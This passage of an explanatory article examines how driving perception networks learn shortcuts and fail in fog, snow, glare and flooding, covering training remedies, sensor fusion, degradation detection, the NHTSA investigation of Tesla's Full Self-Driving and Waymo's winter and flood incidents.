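|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | A mask over the irrelevant cue | Classification: digits, text, medical and flower measurements |
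| Attention penalty | A mask over the relevant objects | Robot arms, in simulation and on a real robot |
| Worst-group training | A group label for each example | Classification: birds, faces, cars, pairs of sentences |
| IRM | An environment label for each example | Classification: coloured digits, animal photographs |
| Spectral decoupling | No labels for the shortcut | Classification: digits, faces, cars, everyday objects |
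| Last Layer Ensemble | The types of shortcut | Classification: cars, everyday objects |
| ITSA | No labels for the shortcut | Driving: distances in real stereo pictures; also street segmentation |
| Priming | A trustworthy part of the input | Driving in CARLA; also animal photographs and simulated robots |
| Random erasing of past frames | The unreliable part of the input | Driving in CARLA; also simulated robots |

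Of the ITSA experiments, the one on street segmentation is closest to the task of finding the road. Chuah and colleagues trained a network on scenes from a video game and tested it on Cityscapes, where ITSA raised its mIoU from 28.7 to 35.4. The Cityscapes test used images taken in clear weather, and none of the stereo tests included snow.

These experiments don't show whether a penalty would help a lane detector find a snow-covered lane. Researchers could test this directly on simulated roads. They could train one detector on ordinary summer roads, a second with a gradient penalty on the paint, and a third with the paint missing from half of the scenes. They would then compare all three on clear roads and in heavy snow, using roads of several widths so that a detector couldn't succeed by assuming the usual lane position.

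## Extra sensors, self-monitoring and the record on the road

If the camera image contains no evidence of the lane, the car needs another source of information or a way to detect that it can't see. Each remedy has its own version of the shortcut problem. A network that combines sensors can rely on whichever is easiest to use, and software that estimates visibility has to learn from conditions that rarely appear in its training data.

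### Radar, lidar and maps

Radar sends out radio waves and times their echoes. Car radars typically use wavelengths of about four millimetres, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so fog barely weakens the signal. The shift in an echo's frequency also shows how fast an object is approaching. This makes radar good at finding the car ahead in fog. It is little help with lane markings, because paint and tarmac return almost the same echo. Older designs also have trouble telling a stopped car from a bridge or sign above the road, and wet snow on the sensor's cover can block the signal.

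Lidar gives a much finer picture. Paint usually reflects more laser light than tarmac does, so lidar can find dry markings even at night. Fog weakens its signal more than a camera's, because the laser light has to travel to the marking and back. In the fog described earlier, with an attenuation coefficient of 0.02 per metre, a camera receives 14 per cent of the light from a marking 100 metres away. A lidar pulse travels 200 metres through the same fog, which leaves e^(−4), or less than 2 per cent. Droplets and snowflakes near the car also reflect some light back, and software can mistake these echoes for objects. Thick snow hides paint from both lidar and cameras, although the snowbanks in the Finnish scans still showed the width of the road.

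A detailed map already contains the lanes, so the car only has to work out where it is on the map. Ordinary satellite positioning can be off by more than a lane's width, so cars usually match their camera or lidar data to landmarks on the map. Snowbanks can hide those landmarks or change the shape of the roadside. The map also can't show that ploughs have cleared only one track down the middle of a two-lane road.

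### Combining sensors in fog

Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, tried to build a detector that worked in bad weather without training on it. They drove more than 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe with cameras, lidar, radar and a gated camera, which flashes infrared light and times its exposure to skip the light that nearby fog scatters back. The recordings have about 100,000 labels. The 2026 study of synthetic fog took its Seeing Through Fog pictures from these recordings.

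Their network processes each sensor's data separately and exchanges features between the sensors at several stages. It weights each region based on its entropy, a measure of how much the readings there vary. If the values in a small patch occur with shares pᵢ, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A patch of uniform grey has an entropy of 0, and a patch divided equally among four shades has an entropy of 2 bits. When fog washes out part of the camera picture, the entropy there falls and the network relies more on the other sensors for that region.

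The researchers trained the network on clear-weather data and tested it in fog and snow, where it detected objects better than single-sensor networks and earlier fusion methods. That is encouraging, because the weights respond to fog even though the training data contained none. But entropy measures variation, which isn't always useful information. A smooth layer of snow has low entropy even when the camera is working perfectly, and flakes close to the lens add variation unrelated to the road. The test was also limited to detecting road users and did not cover lanes.

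### When one sensor becomes the shortcut

Ordinary training doesn't force a network to use all its sensors. In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning in Multi-modal Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) trained networks on two inputs at once, for tasks such as recognising hand gestures, and measured how much accuracy each input added when the network already had the other. One input consistently added more than the other. The researchers suggest that a network learns quickly from one input and then underuses the other, much as learning a strong cue keeps it from learning a weak one.

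None of those tasks involved driving. But the end-to-end models described at the start reached competitive scores with no view of the road, which suggests that a driving network could underuse its cameras in the same way.

The two-weight model shows how this could happen with lidar and a camera. Suppose, with invented numbers as before, that the model has to decide which side of the car an obstacle is on, using a lidar signal of strength 4 and a camera signal of strength 1. Both signals are always right in training, so the weights again come to 1.18 for the lidar and 0.29 for the camera. Now fog scatters the laser light, and the lidar picks up a weak false echo of strength 1 on the wrong side. The output is 0.29 − 1.18 = −0.89, so the model gives the wrong answer, whereas the camera signal alone would have given 0.29 and the right answer.

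One remedy is to switch off a randomly chosen sensor during training. Suppose a third of the examples have only lidar, a third have only the camera, and a third have both. When the model reaches a margin of 5 on the camera-only examples, its weights are about 1.9 for lidar and 5.0 for the camera. With these weights, the model assigns the right answer a probability of about 95 per cent despite the same false echo. If the camera instead produces a false signal of its usual strength, the lidar signal outweighs it.

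Sensors that fail on the road usually keep sending data. A network that has learned to handle blank lidar input may still rely on false lidar readings from snowflakes, so training should probably include realistic false readings too. Researchers can check for a shortcut by giving the network one sensor at a time, then replacing each sensor's data with a recording from another place. If accuracy hardly changes when the camera images come from a different street, the network isn't using the camera.

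### Detecting a degraded view

Degradation detection software checks whether the sensors still work well enough. Depending on the result, the car can warn the driver, slow down, stop or hand over control. The software can measure physical signs, such as contrast at a known distance, the share of pixels that glare has turned pure white, or a patch of the image that stays the same while the car moves. It can also compare sensors to check, for example, whether radar has detected a car that the camera missed. Developers can also train a network on images labelled by condition, such as clear, foggy or dusty.

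The driving network's own confidence is a poor guide when conditions change, although it would be simpler to use. In the original model, with a marking cue and an edge cue, suppose that fog reduces both cues to 14 per cent of their usual strength. The margin falls from 5 to 0.7, and the model is still right but only 67 per cent confident. On a snowy road, suppose that a rut on the wrong side looks exactly like a painted line. The output is then 0.29 − 4 × 1.18, or about −4.4, and the model is 98.8 per cent confident of the wrong answer. A warning that triggers below 90 per cent confidence would therefore sound in the fog, where the model is right, but not in the snow, where it is wrong.

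A network's confidence also cannot reveal that it is ignoring other evidence, as experiments by Shah and colleagues showed. A separate visibility detector avoids part of this problem, but it may miss a misleading rut in a sharp picture.

A warning also has to come early enough. A car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour covers 30 metres every second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 110 metres to stop. The warning is already late for a stationary obstacle if it comes when the camera can see only 60 metres ahead. (A distracted driver would need longer.)

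A more sensitive detector gives earlier warnings but more false ones. Suppose visibility is poor in one minute out of every thousand, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those minutes but also warns in 1 per cent of clear ones. In 100,000 minutes of driving, it gives 90 correct warnings and 999 false ones. Only about one warning in twelve is correct, so drivers would soon learn to ignore them.

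### The US investigation of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can steer, accelerate and brake on ordinary streets, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. As part of that change, a software update added a degradation detection system.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla using FSD entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. In one crash the Tesla killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly caused an injury.

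On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a required step before the agency can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report in the Malay Mail. NHTSA's new opening document, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. Investigators also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

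By then the agency had changed its description of the suspected defect from the 2024 version, a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility, to the 2026 version, a failure to detect the problem and warn the driver. In the crashes that investigators had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

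Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Its own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. An earlier warning only helps if the driver responds, so the update would not necessarily have prevented those three crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

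The true number of crashes could be higher than the nine known among 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Calculating a crash rate would also require knowing how far FSD drove in fog, glare and dust. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage by weather.

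### The "Radar Saves Us" request

NHTSA's letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, contains 24 requests. In the fourth, the agency asked for emails, meeting notes, safety assessments and test records related to "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had supplied earlier in the investigation. The agency considers the document relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone.

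Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) concludes from the document's title that it almost certainly contains evidence that radar catches situations cameras miss. That guess is plausible, but the article acknowledges that nobody outside the case knows the contents. The document could describe a single test or a proposal that Tesla rejected for good reasons.

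NHTSA also asked Tesla how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. For two versions of its poor-visibility detector, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, Tesla has to say how many training, validation and test examples contain fog, glare or dust, and how often the detector was right or wrong. If those examples are rare, the detector may have the same weakness as the driving network it is supposed to monitor.

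The agency also asked why a 2024 change turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It requested information on changes that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, including whether they affected how many real hazards the system missed. Fewer false alarms could make drivers take the remaining alerts more seriously, but a quieter alert is easier to miss. Tesla's test results would help show whether the alert change was sensible.

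Tesla had until 12 August to answer. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including the one about "Radar Saves Us" (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). An October overview by Digital Trends (2026) still lists the case as an engineering analysis, with no resulting recall.

The public may learn little from Tesla's answers. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

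### Why the crashes do not prove shortcut learning

These records show that FSD had trouble in poor visibility, but not which cues it was using. At least two of the three causes of failure described earlier could explain a missed vehicle. Glare may have turned that part of the image pure white, leaving no evidence of the vehicle. Or the vehicle may have been faint but recognisable, and the network failed to use the evidence that remained. The agency does not name snow among the conditions in these crashes, so the records also provide no direct evidence about buried lane markings.

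The agency has asked for the video from each crash and for drawings of the path FSD planned. The video would allow the labelling test described earlier, and Tesla's engineers could edit individual cues and rerun the same version of the network. Without tests like these, shortcut learning is only a reasonable suspicion about some of the crashes.

### Tesla's case for cameras

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that people drive with their eyes and brains, so cars should be able to drive with cameras and neural networks. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes this argument and objects that a car could use technology that perceives more than people can. The comparison also sets a low standard for fog, because people drive badly in it and often too fast.

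Musk's other argument is that ordinary radar adds more noise than information. In private messages published by Electrek, he conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed. Electrek disputes this, saying high-resolution radar is now widely available. It also mentions reports that Tesla's engineers tried to talk him out of removing radar.

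A simple calculation can show when the argument about noise is right. As an invented example, suppose a camera estimates the distance to the car ahead with a typical error of 1 metre, and radar has an independent typical error of 3 metres. Averaging the two equally gives a typical error of about 1.6 metres, which is worse than the camera alone. Giving the camera 90 per cent of the weight and radar 10 per cent reduces the error to 0.95 metres. Adding radar can therefore make the estimate worse if the two are combined badly, and in clear weather even the best combination improves it only slightly.

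In fog, the camera's error might rise to 10 metres while the radar's stays at 3. If the system still weights the two sensors as it does in clear weather, the combined error is 9 metres, but the best weights for fog reduce it to 2.9. Radar is therefore most valuable in the conditions that NHTSA is investigating, provided the system can detect that the camera has become unreliable. Musk's argument looks fairly strong for an older radar on a clear day, but weak for a good radar in fog.

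Tesla also claimed in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the camera degradation caused by glare, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that closed the first stage of the investigation. If the method uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture, it could recover detail that the processing throws away. It could not recover detail where light has pushed the sensor to its maximum reading or where dirt covers the lens. In July the agency asked for the tests behind the claim and for Tesla's assessment of whether photon-counting would have helped in each crash.

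Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a group of early users on 21 November 2026, with a wide release due in December. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes, in which Tesla says it trained the vision network on millions of internet videos and claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. Such varied training could give the network a wider range of cues, as large-scale pretraining seems to do elsewhere. However, Tesla doesn't explain in the notes how it measured the improvement.

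The promised changes also include better speed control in bad weather and better avoidance of deep standing water, but the notes don't mention fog, glare or the degraded-visibility alert. One change makes driver monitoring less strict in the faster driving profiles, which seems unwise while the regulator is asking whether drivers get enough warning to take over.

### Waymo's sensors and winter tests

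Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers without a driver who could take over, so its cars have to cope with poor visibility or stop. Its newest vehicle, the Ojai, has 13 cameras, five lidars and six radars, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2026). The older Jaguar taxis have 29 cameras. Waymo designed the new system partly for snowy roads.

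Waymo says in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep its sensors clear. These deal with slush on the lens more directly than any training method could. The software also distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and slows the car when it detects poor grip. Waymo tests on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation, where it can practise rare events such as the snowfall in New Orleans the previous winter.

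By October 2025 Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Its fully autonomous driving totaled more than 100 million miles by then, so snow was a very small part of its driving. The company doesn't report how often its test drivers had to take over in snow, or how well the system finds a lane when snow covers the lines.

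Waymo published video from six snowy locations in March 2026. *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the Philadelphia clip shows a freshly ploughed street with a light dusting of snow, but that the cars faced harder conditions in New York, Denver and Detroit. Waymo said its cars could already steer around snowbanks, but it was still improving where they stopped to drop off passengers. A few clips chosen by the company can show that its cars sometimes manage in snow, but not how often they fail.

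Denver had an unusually warm and dry winter that year, and the cars there still had people in the driver's seat. Fish (2026), in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, quotes Waymo's reply that what one vehicle learns elsewhere benefits the whole fleet. That may well be true of driving on snow in general, but it is less certain for how particular streets look, given how much some networks memorise places.

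Waymo opened its Denver service in September 2026. In late November it was still testing its vehicles in snow and winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The Denver service has not yet run through a full winter, so its safety record so far provides little evidence about driving on snow-covered roads.

### Flooded streets

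Waymo has had more documented trouble with water than with snow. After an incident in extreme weather in San Antonio in April 2026, the company recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because of a fault in how they detected road conditions. Il Messaggero's *Robotaxi, Waymo sospende i servizi in autostrada negli Usa* reports that Waymo later stopped all service in Atlanta after two cars got stuck on flooded roads. The company also paused service in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio before expected storms.

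More sensors don't necessarily solve this problem. Cameras, lidar and radar can all help find the surface of the water, but none of them reliably measures how deep muddy water is. A car can estimate the depth from a map of the road's height, or from how far the water comes up a kerb or another car's wheels. A network that has learned only to recognise a smooth, unobstructed surface as road could do badly here. It isn't clear from the public reports whether that happened in San Antonio.

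Waymo's cars made a different kind of mistake in San Francisco in November, when they stopped in flooded streets and blocked intersections (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). They apparently could not or would not drive through the water. Stopping is usually safer for the passenger than driving into a flood, but a stopped car can block an ambulance. Waymo suspended the service, and did so again on 23 November before the next storms arrived.

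This second pause relied on a weather forecast instead of the cars' own sensors. A forecast can keep cars off the road before visibility gets worse or water rises, and it doesn't depend on a network recognising its own mistakes. But pauses make Waymo's safety record hard to compare with Tesla's. Waymo can withdraw its whole fleet before a storm, while a Tesla owner who drives into fog with FSD on depends on the car's warning and their own judgement.
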